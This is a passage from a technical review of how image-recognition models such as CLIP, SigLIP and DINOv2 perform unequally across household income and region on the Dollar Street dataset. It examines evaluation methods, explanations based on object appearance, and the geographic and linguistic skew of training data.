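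Goyal and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating accuracy for each home first and then averaging over homes. This also gives every home equal weight, however many photographs it has, so the result is a better measure of how well a model serves households than an average over photographs. For example, if one home has 135 photographs and 80% accuracy, and another has 15 photographs and 40% accuracy, the average over photographs is 76%, while the average over homes is 60%.

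Researchers who prefer to average over photographs can still get valid confidence intervals by resampling whole homes. They draw homes at random with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the gap varies. To compare two models, they should use the same draws for both, since both are tested on the same difficult homes.

Neither method can rescue a group with hardly any homes in it. Goyal and colleagues consider single countries too small for meaningful confidence intervals.

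### Separating income from region

Poor and rich homes in Dollar Street tend to come from different regions, so an income gap can look like a regional one. Gustafson and colleagues count 2,141 low-income images from Africa but only 280 high-income ones, so they present results by region as well as by income.

Published figures for one model allow a rough separation. *DINOv2* (2023) introduces an image encoder trained without captions and tests it with Goyal and colleagues' procedure. Its accuracy is 67.4% for low-income homes, 83.3% for medium and 90.5% for high. If income were all that mattered, each region's accuracy would simply follow from its mixture of homes. For Africa, with 37 low-income, 23 medium and 3 high-income homes, that would be

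(37 × 67.4 + 23 × 83.3 + 3 × 90.5) / 63 = 74.3%

The table repeats the calculation for the other regions, assuming that *DINOv2* used the same 289 homes:

| Region | Low-income homes | Medium | High | Accuracy predicted from income alone | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 37 | 23 | 3 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Asia | 20 | 111 | 17 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Americas | 5 | 26 | 13 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
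| Europe | 0 | 17 | 17 | 86.9 | 89.7 |

Income alone predicts the figures for Africa and Asia almost exactly and underestimates those for the Americas and Europe by about 3 points. It would account for about 12.6 points of the 15.7-point gap between Africa and Europe. Region alone predicts the income gap much less accurately. If only region mattered, low-income homes would reach 77.4% and high-income homes 85.1%, a gap of under 8 points, but the actual gap is 23.1 points.

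Income explains most of DINOv2's regional gap, but region explains less than half of its income gap. The calculation can't detect whether the effect of income differs between regions. These proportions might also be different for CLIP, which is a contrastive vision-language model, unlike DINOv2.

A more direct approach is to compare homes within one region. DeVries and colleagues did this for India, the country with the most photographs, and found that accuracy still tended to rise with income across 2,221 images. They conclude that location and income both contribute. But each income group had only about 200 images, or about three homes at the dataset's average of 77 images per home. Income within India may also be correlated with other differences, such as whether a home is in a city or a village. DeVries and colleagues tested conventional classifiers, while Nwatu and colleagues tested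 CLIP but report recall by income and by country separately.

A regression could use all the homes at once:

log-odds of a correct result = a + b × log(income) + region + topic + home

The region and topic terms account for differences between continents and between kinds of object, and the home term accounts for similarities among photographs from the same household. This leaves b as the effect of income among homes in the same region, for the same topic. Most of the information would come from Asia, which has a fair number of homes at every income level. The dataset has no low-income European homes, so no statistical method can determine from it how a model would perform on them.

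### What GeoDE can add

GeoDE, a collection of object photographs from around the world, records the region of each picture but not the household's income. It can show, for example, whether a model recognizes objects equally well in photographs from Africa and Europe, but not whether any difference comes from wealth.

GeoDE is a much easier test than Dollar Street. Across the models in *SigLIP 2*, zero-shot accuracy is 90.6% to 95.7% on GeoDE and 50.1% to 57.2% on Dollar Street. Models make so few errors on GeoDE that it can reveal little difference between newer ones. Part of the difference in accuracy between the two datasets may come from how the pictures were collected. *DIG In* (2023), which uses both datasets to judge AI-generated images, notes that Dollar Street concentrates on remote, low-income places and sets no minimum size for the object in the picture. GeoDE's pictures were crowdsourced,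 which probably excludes many of the poorest homes.

GeoDE is still a useful check. If a model does well in every GeoDE region but fails on Dollar Street's images of poor homes, geography alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

Nwatu and colleagues suggest evaluating models by location and income where location data exist, since income can often be inferred from location. That may work for neighborhoods, but a continent is far too broad to indicate income. The Asian homes in the table above range from the lowest income group to the highest, so a single figure for Asia would hide the differences between income groups.

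### What papers report

Several model papers break down Dollar Street results by income, but they rarely report the same figures. *DINOv2* gives accuracy for three income groups and four regions, which made the calculation above possible. Its text puts the difference between high- and low-income homes at 31.7%, which does not match its own table. The table shows a gap of 23.1 points, which makes low-income accuracy 25.5% lower than high-income accuracy, or high-income accuracy 34.3% higher than low-income accuracy. Readers can correct the error only because the paper also reports each group's accuracy.

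*SigLIP 2* reports overall accuracy and the largest accuracy gap between income levels, but not the accuracy at each level. For its L/16 model at 256 pixels, these figures are 55.2% and 31.1 percentage points. If there were four equally large income groups, accuracy for the worst-served group could be from about 32% to 47%.

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), a paper on the SEER models, emphasizes relative improvement over an older kind of model, which was 23% for low-income homes and smallest for high-income homes. A larger relative improvement for low-income homes does not necessarily narrow the gap. If accuracy rose from 40% to 49.2% for low-income homes (a 23% improvement) and from 80% to 90% for high-income homes (a 12.5% improvement), the gap would grow from 40 to 40.8 points.

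Other work reports results by income where they are easy to overlook. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data, compares filtering methods in tables of results on ImageNet, on retrieval and on average over 38 datasets. These tables have no columns for income groups, and the analysis by income is in an appendix. A developer who picked a filter from the tables would not see how it affected accuracy on images of poor homes.

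A complete report would need little extra computation, since Dollar Street already records each photograph's home, income and country. It would contain:

- the task, the prompts, the list of labels and the number of guesses allowed, together with the treatment of duplicate photographs. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) runs its baseline evaluation with two different mappings from Dollar Street labels to ImageNet classes, because the models it tests can't take the original labels;
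- the income limits of each group in dollars, with the number of homes as well as images;
- accuracy or recall for every group, before and after adjusting for the mixture of topics;
- confidence intervals based on homes, including one for the difference between any two models that the paper compares;
- results by income within each region, leaving blank the combinations with too few homes.

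## The view that household objects look different at different incomes

One explanation for the gap in accuracy is that a single term covers a wider range of objects in poor homes than in rich ones. Under the topic "toilet paper", Nwatu and colleagues found Dollar Street photographs of things including paper rolls, newspaper, leaves, grass and water. They think objects vary more among poorer households because these households more often have to improvise and because their belongings are less standardized. A model that learned the term mostly from pictures of white rolls will give a photograph of leaves a low score.

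The surroundings also vary. DeVries and colleagues pointed out that in a home without a bathroom, the toothbrush is kept elsewhere, so a photo of it lacks the sinks and tiles that usually help a model identify it. They based this explanation on examples and did not measure how often it applied.

Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training images and its test images. Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, define them separately. Subpopulation shift means that a topic contains a different mixture of objects in training and testing:

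P_train(image | topic) ≠ P_test(image | topic)

Context shift means that the objects appear in different surroundings:

P_train(surroundings | topic) ≠ P_test(surroundings | topic)

In the Dollar Street photographs, both the objects in a category and their settings vary by continent. Brooms make up a larger share of "cleaning equipment" in Africa, Asia and South America than in North America and Europe. Toothbrush photographs from North America and Europe mostly show bathrooms, while those from the other continents show many other settings, including walls and roofs.

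### Why one query suits a varied topic badly

Variety is a particular problem in zero-shot tasks because the program compares every photograph with a single text embedding per topic. Suppose two photographs of the same topic have embeddings 60 degrees apart. A text embedding halfway between them is the best compromise and scores 0.87 with both. If the photographs are 90 degrees apart, the best compromise scores only 0.71. CLIP's real scores are far below these limits, but the trade-off is similar, and a text embedding closer to paper rolls will usually be farther from leaves.

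Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) show in *Embracing Diversity* how large the effect can be in classification. CLIP recognized 97.3% of typical pears, but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. They also found that, across several models, accuracy was lower for ImageNet categories whose image embeddings were more spread out.

The information needed to recognize unusual forms is often present in the embeddings. When Moayeri and colleagues added the word "molten" to "cake", CLIP became much better at separating molten cakes from other objects. They built a classifier on this idea:

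1. A language model lists variations of each category, such as its possible states, kinds and surroundings, along with different countries and income levels.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns each variation into an embedding.
3. The category's score for a photograph is the average of its 16 highest alignment scores, so a photograph can do well by matching only a few of the variations.

On Dollar Street, this raised accuracy for the worst-served income group from 34.8% to 37.2% and overall accuracy from 51.5% to 52.7%. Adding random words to the prompts instead left that group at 35.0%, so the improvement probably came from the descriptions and not just from the extra text.

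The larger gain for the worst-served group fits the view that household objects look different at different incomes, but that group's gap with the overall average shrank only from 16.8 to 15.5 points. Either the single text embedding is a minor cause of the gap, or the language model's lists left out the forms that matter, since a list of kinds of toilet paper, for example, is unlikely to include grass.

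### Which topics have similar embeddings

Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP's image embeddings to look for evidence that objects vary in appearance. They grouped the photographs by topic, country and income level, and averaged the embeddings in each group. Beds in poor Malawian homes, for example, were represented by one vector, which they could compare with every other group's vector using cosine similarity.

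Some of the closest matches were between quite different things. Beds in poor Malawian homes resembled walls in rich French homes, and toilets in poor Nigerian homes resembled backyards in rich Chinese homes. Washing clothes in poor Nigerian homes resembled doing dishes in rich Nepalese homes.

To see how common such matches were, Nwatu and colleagues took the ten most visually similar topics for each group and used a language model to compare the topics' names, counting two topics as related if their names had a similarity above 0.7. For poor homes, 47% of the visually similar topics were unrelated in meaning, compared with 33% for rich homes. An image of a bed in a poor home is therefore more likely than one from a rich home to have an embedding close to that of a different object.

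Nwatu and colleagues conclude that topics look more varied in poor homes. The percentages do not measure that directly, because averaging the embeddings removes the variation within each group. If every bed in a set of poor homes were the same mat on the same earth floor, the beds would not vary, but photographs of beds could still resemble photographs of floors. A more direct test would compare photographs of the same topic with each other within each income level.

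Even so, confusion between topics matters for retrieval. If photographs of beds have embeddings close to those of walls and floors, a search for "bed" is less likely to rank the beds above the walls and floors.

The similarities are also hard to interpret because they come from CLIP itself. Nwatu and colleagues compared toilets, backyards, beds and floors across Nigeria, Colombia and India, and found that topics from poor homes tended to resemble each other rather than their counterparts in rich homes. These things may really look alike, but a model that had learned little about poor homes might also give all their photographs similar embeddings, based on shared features such as bare walls, even if a person could easily tell a bed from a toilet. Dollar Street also has only about six homes per country on average, so a vector for one topic, country and income level may represent only one or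 two households.

### Sixteen ways for a photograph to differ

Gustafson and colleagues asked people to judge the differences instead. They used about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs whose topics have counterparts in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. For each topic they chose three prototypes, usually the photographs that a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) classified correctly with the highest confidence. Annotators compared every other photograph of the topic with these three and marked how it differed.

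Annotators chose from sixteen factors: pose, background, pattern, color, shape, texture, subcategory (different type or breed), style, a larger or smaller object, brighter or darker lighting, a partial view, multiple objects, and an object or person blocking the view. They marked an average of 3.2 factors per photograph.

Annotators marked pose, background and pattern most often at every income level, and most factors differed only slightly between income groups. The exception was texture, which they marked in 10.2% of low-income, 4.2% of medium-income and 2.0% of high-income images. The low-income group covers only households with incomes below about $90 a month.

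To compare whole topics, Gustafson and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For each topic and income group, they converted the factor counts into shares that add up to 1. If p and q are the shares of a factor in two income groups, and m is the average of p and q, then

distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

where each sum runs over all the factors. With this logarithm, the distance is 0 if the two groups have identical shares and 1 if they have no factors in common. Suppose that annotators used only two factors for sofas, and that texture made up 50% of the marks in poor homes and 10% in rich homes, with pose making up the rest. The distance would be 0.38.

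Roofs, ceilings, diapers, radios and floors differed most between low- and high-income homes, while vegetable plots and bikes differed little. The topics whose factors differed most between income groups also had the largest gaps in CLIP's classification accuracy. The gap was three times as large for the top quarter of topics as for the bottom quarter.

The retrieval results partly match this pattern. Toilet paper and wardrobes, which have some of the widest recall gaps, are among the ten topics that differ most between low- and high-income homes. Chickens, which have a narrow recall gap, differ a lot between regions but are not among the topics that differ most by income.

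This is the best evidence that appearance matters, but it is weakened by how the researchers chose the prototypes. A photograph counts as different if it differs from what a ResNet-50 recognizes easily. Other models tend to fail on similar topics, so the method itself produces some association between "different" photographs and errors. The ResNet-50 was also more accurate on richer homes, so most of the prototypes probably came from them. If people had chosen typical objects from each income group, annotators might have marked a tiled floor for its texture instead.

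However, the choice of prototypes cannot easily explain why texture stands out. If photographs from poor homes looked less like the prototypes in every way, annotators should also have marked pose, background and pattern more often for those homes, but they did so only slightly or not at all. This is also a problem for the appearance view, because on most of the sixteen factors, photographs from poor homes are about as close to the prototypes as photographs from rich homes. The list of factors may be too coarse to capture the differences, since "shape" covers both a slightly rounder sink and a bucket used as a sink.

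The Jensen-Shannon distance also tends to be larger for small samples, because chance alone makes their distributions look uneven. A topic with few photographs from poor homes could therefore appear to vary more than it does.

In the first version of their paper, Gustafson and colleagues concluded that the factor labels "can explain" the differences in performance. In the published version, *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, they instead call the labels "indicative" and acknowledge that the analysis is "inherently not causal". Earth floors and dark rooms may occur in the same homes, so a model's errors could be associated with both even if only one caused them.

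### Which differences accompany errors

Gustafson and colleagues also examined which factors were unusually common among CLIP's errors. They used an error ratio:

error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all images with the factor) / share of all images with the factor

If annotators marked a factor in 10% of all images and 25% of misclassified ones, the error ratio would be (25 − 10) / 10, or +1.5. The factor would be 2.5 times as common among misclassified images as among all images. A ratio of 0 means it is equally common in both. The paper describes a ratio of 2 as "2x more likely", but by its formula the factor would be three times as common.

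Across all incomes, CLIP's highest ratios were +0.88 for texture, +0.76 for occlusion (another object blocking the view) and +0.73 for objects that appeared smaller than in the prototypes. In low-income homes, the highest were +1.7 for texture, +1.2 for occlusion and +0.9 for darker lighting. The lighting may have more to do with the quality of the photograph than with the object. In high-income homes, objects that appeared smaller had the highest ratio, at +2.8, and texture was not among the top five factors.

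Some topics had their own patterns. For toilet paper in low-income homes, for example, the ratios were +3.3 for texture and +2.7 for shape, as one would expect if some of the photographs show leaves or grass.

The ratios for texture look less impressive next to the number of photographs involved:

| Income group | Images marked for texture | Error ratio for texture | CLIP's top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
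| Low | 10.2% | +1.7 | 66.9% |
| Medium | 4.2% | +0.6 | 83.4% |
| High | 2.0% | Not in the top five | 92.6% |

The ratio of +1.7 seems to compare CLIP's errors on photographs from low-income homes with photographs from homes of all incomes, about 5% of which have a texture mark. On that reading, about 13% of the errors in low-income homes have the mark, but if the comparison were only with other low-income images, the figure would be about 28%. Combining the three income groups would give an overall ratio of about +0.9 on the first reading and about +1.7 on the second. The overall ratio is +0.88, so the first reading is almost certainly right.

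Texture marks are only about 1.3 times as common among CLIP's low-income errors (13%) as among all low-income images (10.2%). Most of the high ratio arises because texture-marked photographs are more common in poor homes, not because CLIP does much worse on those photographs than on others from the same homes.

This also limits how much of the income gap texture could explain. CLIP misclassified about 33% of low-income images. If it had correctly classified all of those marked for texture, its accuracy for low-income homes would have risen by about 4 points, a small part of the 25.7-point gap. On the second reading, it would have risen by only about 9 points.

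### Retraining a model to rely less on texture

Unlike error ratios, an experiment can test causes. Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had trained to rely less on texture. The Geirhos method repaints training photographs in the styles of different artworks, so that an object's shape still helps to identify it but its surface does not. Both networks learned from the standard version of ImageNet.

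| Images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained to rely less on texture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Low-income, marked for texture | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| Africa, marked for texture | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| Asia, marked for texture | 24.4% | 25.0% |

Top-5 accuracy rose by 4.1 points on texture-marked, low-income images, which is the direction the appearance view predicts, but these images are only a tenth of all low-income images. That gain alone would raise accuracy for low-income homes by about 0.4 points. Accuracy over all images rose by 0.8 points, so the experiment does not show that the income gap became smaller.

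The gain is also uncertain because it was measured on few photographs. The comparison covered about half of the Dollar Street topics, which probably left between 100 and 200 texture-marked photographs from low-income homes. A gain of 4.1 points would mean the retrained network classified about five to eight more of them correctly.

ResNet-50 is not a contrastive model, and the result may not apply to CLIP. Researchers often test reliance on texture with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), ResNet-50 classifies these pictures by shape in only 22% of cases, compared with 96% for people. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models rely on shape more than models trained in other ways, even when CLIP's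 image encoder is a convolutional network. CLIP may therefore gain less from this kind of retraining.

Ordinary convolutional networks may not depend mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that pictures with conflicting cues force an artificial choice. They instead removed shape, texture and color information in a controlled way and measured how much performance fell. They found that the networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts of an object.

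Gustafson and colleagues found that texture, occlusion and shape were among the factors most associated with errors in every model they compared, including convolutional networks and transformers. A preference for texture in one type of network therefore cannot explain the pattern. An image marked as different in texture may often differ in other ways too. An earth floor differs from a tiled one in color and pattern as well as texture, and the rest of the room usually differs too.

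### Recognizing whole rooms

If differences in appearance explain the lower accuracy, models should also have trouble recognizing rooms in low-income homes. Greene, Josyula and colleagues tested this in *Digital divides in scene recognition* (2024), using 1,193 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms in 54 countries. None of the photographs contained people. The researchers limited the number of images from each country so that heavily photographed countries would not dominate.

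All six convolutional networks tested were trained or fine-tuned on Places, a collection of web photographs in 365 scene categories. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was 55% on the standard Places test but 33% on the Dollar Street rooms. These scores are only roughly comparable, because the Places test covers all 365 categories and the Dollar Street test covers only four.

Greene and colleagues then used a regression to predict whether a network would classify a photograph correctly. The predictors included the logarithm of the family's income and the country's level on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. The regression also allowed for some images being harder and some networks being better than others. The coefficient for income was 1.16 for top-1 accuracy and 1.55 for top-5.

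These coefficients are changes in log-odds. If the study used natural logarithms of income, multiplying a family's income by 2.7 would multiply the odds of a correct top-1 result by about 3.2, raising a photograph's chance of success from 30% to 58%, for example. If the study used base-10 logarithms, the same improvement would require ten times the income.

For 27% of the photographs, the networks' top five predictions included a category such as "slum", "jail cell", "junkyard" or "ruin", and this happened more often for poorer families. These labels are offensive when applied to someone's home, but they suggest why the networks misclassified the photographs. A bare concrete bedroom may look more like the jail cells in Places than like its bedrooms.

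Greene and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, a generative vision-language model from OpenAI, by asking it to name the type of place. Its accuracy rose with the country's level of development:

| Human Development Index | GPT-4V accuracy | Vague answers, such as "room" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% |
| High | 79% | 15% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% |

Family income predicted GPT-4V's accuracy with a coefficient of 1.04, and development level had no significant additional effect. So at least one generative model was also less accurate for poorer homes, although GPT-4V is now several generations old. Some of its apparent errors may have been cautious answers, since it answered vaguely more often for these homes. The study used CLIP only to measure whether photographs were closer to positive or negative words, so it does not show how well CLIP recognizes rooms.

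The researchers repeated the tests on photographs from Airbnb, using only the cheaper half of listings in each area. In a sample of about 1,000 photographs from 12 countries, the convolutional networks were still less accurate for less developed countries. GPT-4V was almost as accurate for the least developed countries (79%) as for the most developed (82%). Within the United States, its accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones.

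The small international gap for GPT-4V fits the appearance view, because Airbnb rooms furnished for paying guests probably look much the same in any country. But hosts also have a reason to take bright, well-composed pictures, which could produce the same result. Hosts in poor countries are also unlikely to be among the poorest families there.

### Different from what?

Whether an object looks unusual depends on the images a model was trained on. A clay jug is an unusual refrigerator to a model that learned the word mostly from pictures of electric appliances. If most of the refrigerators in CLIP's training data had been clay jugs, the built-in refrigerator from a rich home would have had the low score instead.

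Prabhu and colleagues came close to testing this view. They trained one ResNet-50 on Dollar Street photographs from North America and Europe and another on photographs from Africa, Asia and South America, then tested both on the same new photographs from Africa, Asia and South America. The first network was 54.7% accurate and the second 67.7%, so the objects in the test photographs cannot have been impossible to recognize.

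Some of the 13-point difference may come from the amount of training data. The network trained on Africa, Asia and South America had about 7,000 images, while the other had about 2,600. The study also compared continents rather than income groups, and it tested conventional classifiers.

Prabhu and colleagues tried to adapt the first network by showing it unlabeled photographs from Africa, Asia and South America. The best method raised accuracy to 58.7%, which closed less than a third of the gap with the second network. The adapted network still tended to lag furthest behind on topics whose mixture of objects differed most between the two sets of continents (a correlation of 0.44 across the 40 topics with the largest differences). The network evidently needed to learn which names went with the photographs, in addition to seeing them.

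The appearance view therefore depends on a claim about training data, and much of the evidence for it would look the same if the only problem were a shortage of images from poor homes. The two explanations predict different results only if objects in poor homes are more varied. For example, a model could be trained on 1,000 pictures of toilet paper from rich homes and 1,000 from poor homes. If nearly all the pictures from rich homes showed rolls, while those from poor homes were split evenly among five forms, the model would have about 1,000 examples of rolls from rich homes but only 200 of each form from poor homes. If the income gap persisted after such balanced training, that would be strong evidence that variety itself makes objects in poor homes harder to recognize, provided that the photographs were equally clear and the labels equally accurate.

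## The view that training data contain too few lower-income images

The income gap may come from the training data if a clay jug is an unusual refrigerator for CLIP only because those data contain so many electric ones. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on web collections, which include a picture only if someone has taken it and posted it online with a caption. Poor households do this less often than rich ones, and visitors to their homes have little reason to publish pictures of everyday items such as toilet paper. Online shops, estate agents and hotels publish pictures of household objects every day, but mostly of new products and well-furnished rooms.

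Keeping only images with English captions narrows the sample further. A family in rural Bangladesh that does post a picture of its stove will probably caption it in Bengali, so this filter would remove the picture.

If this view is right, photographs of low-income homes should be scarce in the training data, and the gap in retrieval accuracy between income groups should narrow when developers train models on a broader collection of images.

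### Where the images come from

When DeVries and colleagues found the income gap in 2019, they also mapped where the images came from in three collections commonly used to train and test image models: ImageNet, OpenImages and COCO, a set of captioned everyday scenes. The collections do not record locations, so the researchers looked up the locations of photographs that came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. All three collections had far too few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations.

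DeVries and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the use of English. The creators of image collections usually started from a list of English words and searched the web for images with matching tags. This method misses objects that have no English name, as well as other countries' versions of objects that do. When they searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different.

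CLIP-style models learn from much larger collections. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, examined three of them: Re-LAION (a cleaned-up version of LAION), DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. They took English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as "house", "kitchen" or "flag", and worked out the country in three steps:

1. A language model extracts any place names from the caption.
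2. A program looks up similar names in GeoNames, a database of places.
3. The language model chooses a country, with those candidates in view.

A separate classifier then removed images that did not show the thing in question. The method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93 on 5,000 captions that the researchers labeled by hand. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, so a failure to recognize their place names probably did not cause the skew.

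The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the images with an identifiable country. Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, supplied 3.8%, and South America supplied 1.8%. These shares varied greatly with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% among Re-LAION's Spanish captions.

Basu and colleagues also measured how varied the images were, using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures in a set. For example, 100 images would score 5 if they consisted of five completely dissimilar pictures, each repeated 20 times. In Re-LAION, images of shops from a single country scored 16.4 on average, while kitchens and bedrooms scored 4.6, the lowest of the 20 things. Web data may therefore show especially little variety in the insides of homes. But the scores were based on similarities between CLIP embeddings,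 which may miss some real differences between kitchens.

### Why geography is only a stand-in for income

These figures are for countries, but the income gap is between households. A photograph from Nigeria may show an expensive apartment in Lagos, and one from the United States may show a poor home.

The number of images from a country correlated strongly with its total GDP, at 0.82 across the three collections. But a country with one of the world's largest economies can still have many poor households, as India does. GDP per person is a closer measure of household income, and its correlation with the number of images in Re-LAION was only 0.22. The correlation with the number of internet users was 0.34, which is also weak support for a view based on who is online. The United States has both the largest economy and the most images, so it may account for much of the strong correlation with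 total GDP.

Captions are also least informative about the rooms most relevant to household images. More than 80% of the captions that mention a kitchen, a living room or a toilet don't give a location. Those that do may come disproportionately from hotels and property advertisements, where location is a selling point.

In the Dollar Street results, accuracy varies with income separately from location, even within India. Web data contain too few images from poor regions, so it is reasonable to infer that they also contain too few images of poor homes, but nobody has counted the homes in these collections by income.

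### Training the same model on English and global data

Pouget and colleagues tested the effect of training data by changing the data and keeping everything else the same. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's collection of web images:

- English: only the pairs with English captions.
- Global: pairs in all languages, with minimal filtering.
- Translated: the same images as the global version, with the other captions machine-translated into English.

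Every model had the same architecture, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and processed 10 billion pairs during training. Equal computing budgets matter because a model that trains for longer usually performs better whatever the data. Pouget and colleagues also trained three models on each version, starting from different random seeds, to separate the effect of the data from luck. The table gives the average results in percent:

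| Test | English | Global | Translated | Translated minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, classification | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| GeoDE, classification | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 | +1.0 |
| World landmarks, classification | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| ImageNet, classification | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 | −2.1 |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 | −5.3 |
| COCO, finding a caption's image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 | −5.1 |

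All the differences in the last column are statistically significant. The largest gain is on the landmark test, where the errors illustrate what English data leave out. The English models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

Pouget and colleagues compared zero-shot classification accuracy across four income groups. The English model correctly classified 29.9% of photographs from homes with incomes of up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those from homes with incomes above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points.

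Global data therefore narrowed the gap by about 5 points, or 16%. Part of that narrowing may reflect lower accuracy for richer homes, because average accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. If the four income groups were equal in size and the change in accuracy decreased in equal steps from poorest to richest, the poorest group would have gained about 4 points and the richest would have lost about 1. Accuracy did fall for photographs from North America and Europe, while it rose for those from Africa and South America.

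#### The importance of translation

Adding untranslated global data raised Dollar Street accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The translated version contained the same images, so adding images was not enough. The test prompts are in English, and a model trained on pictures of Kenyan stoves with only Swahili captions has had little chance to link them to the word "stove".

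Another test by Pouget and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a simple classifier on each image encoder's embeddings to predict the country of a Dollar Street photograph, using up to 25 examples per country. This test uses no text encoder. Accuracy was 24.4% for the English model, 30.1% for the global model and 29.2% for the translated one. The global model's image encoder had evidently learned to distinguish photographs from different countries at least as well as the translated model's, but the global model could not use all of that knowledge when given English object names.

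Prabhu and colleagues found a similar result with conventional classifiers, which gained much less from unlabeled photographs of other continents than from labeled ones. The shortage may therefore be of suitable image-text pairs, not just images. Unlike translating the training captions, translating a search query leaves the model unchanged.

#### The cost on other benchmarks

The translated models did worse on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries. Developers who judge training data by these benchmarks will conclude that English captions are better, as many have. CLIP and the original SigLIP were both trained on English text.

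Pouget and colleagues looked for a compromise by switching data late in training or mixing the two versions throughout. They scored these models on landmarks and ImageNet:

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| English, then translated for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Translated, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
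| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part translated | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixed throughout, in equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |

Finishing with English data restored almost all of the ImageNet accuracy but lost more than half of the gain in landmark accuracy. Finishing with translated data gave about the same landmark accuracy but lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly 2 points. Mixing worked at least as well as switching, but it requires training a new model from the start. Pouget and colleagues found that training an existing model for another 50,000 steps was often enough, and this took less than a twelfth as much computation.

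These compromises may not work as well for images of poor homes. Landmarks are famous places with their own names, and a model can learn to recognize the Milad Tower without learning anything about household objects in Iran. The landmark scores therefore do not show how much of the 5-point reduction in the income gap would remain after a final round of training on English data.

#### What the remaining gap means

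Training data may still contribute to that 84% of the income gap, because Pouget and colleagues changed the language of the data but not the incomes of the homes in them. Data with captions in Japanese, German and French add many pictures from rich homes, and the web in every language may contain few pictures from poor ones.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports the languages of the web pages in a similar Google collection that had not been filtered by language or quality. English made up 35.4% and Japanese 8.8%. Hindi made up 0.27%, less than Danish at 0.37%, although Hindi has far more speakers. Bengali made up 0.11% and Swahili 0.05%. Removing the English filter from such data therefore still leaves a strong imbalance between languages, which existed before developers downloaded any pages. The percentages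 are somewhat uncertain because they rely on the language each page declares in its code.

The experiment held the model and the amount of computation constant, so it shows that the choice of data affects the gap. It also indicates that developers can expect only limited gains from dropping the English filter alone.

### Training on a hundred times as many images

More data might help even if the mixture stayed the same, because rare objects would appear more often. Wang and colleagues tested this with a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times the size of WebLI. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, then trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each sample and on the full collection. Every model processed 100 billion pairs, so those trained on the smallest sample processed each pair about 100 times.

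The paper reports most results as error rates, which fall as a model improves. Converted to zero-shot accuracy, the Dollar Street results are as follows, with incomes per month:

| Model | Different pairs | All homes | Up to $200 | Above $1,998 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1 billion | 48.0 | 29.4 | 62.0 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B | 10 billion | 48.1 | 31.6 | 61.5 | 29.9 |
| ViT-B | 100 billion | 48.4 | 32.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 |
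| ViT-L | 1 billion | 49.8 | 33.7 | 63.4 | 29.7 |
| ViT-L | 10 billion | 51.9 | 35.7 | 65.5 | 29.8 |
| ViT-L | 100 billion | 51.0 | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-H | 1 billion | 50.0 | 32.3 | 64.5 | 32.2 |
| ViT-H | 10 billion | 51.4 | 33.9 | 66.9 | 33.0 |
| ViT-H | 100 billion | 52.6 | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 |

Overall accuracy rose by up to 2.6 points with more training data. The income gap narrowed by 3.5 points for the smallest model, ViT-B, but hardly changed for the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion examples reduces disparities between groups, but for income, only the ViT-B results support that conclusion.

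Some of these differences may be due to chance. The error rates are consistent with a test set of about 1,077 photographs per income group, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a single gap, without accounting for photographs from the same home. Comparing two models on the same photographs is more precise, but a change of less than a point is still weak evidence of a real difference.

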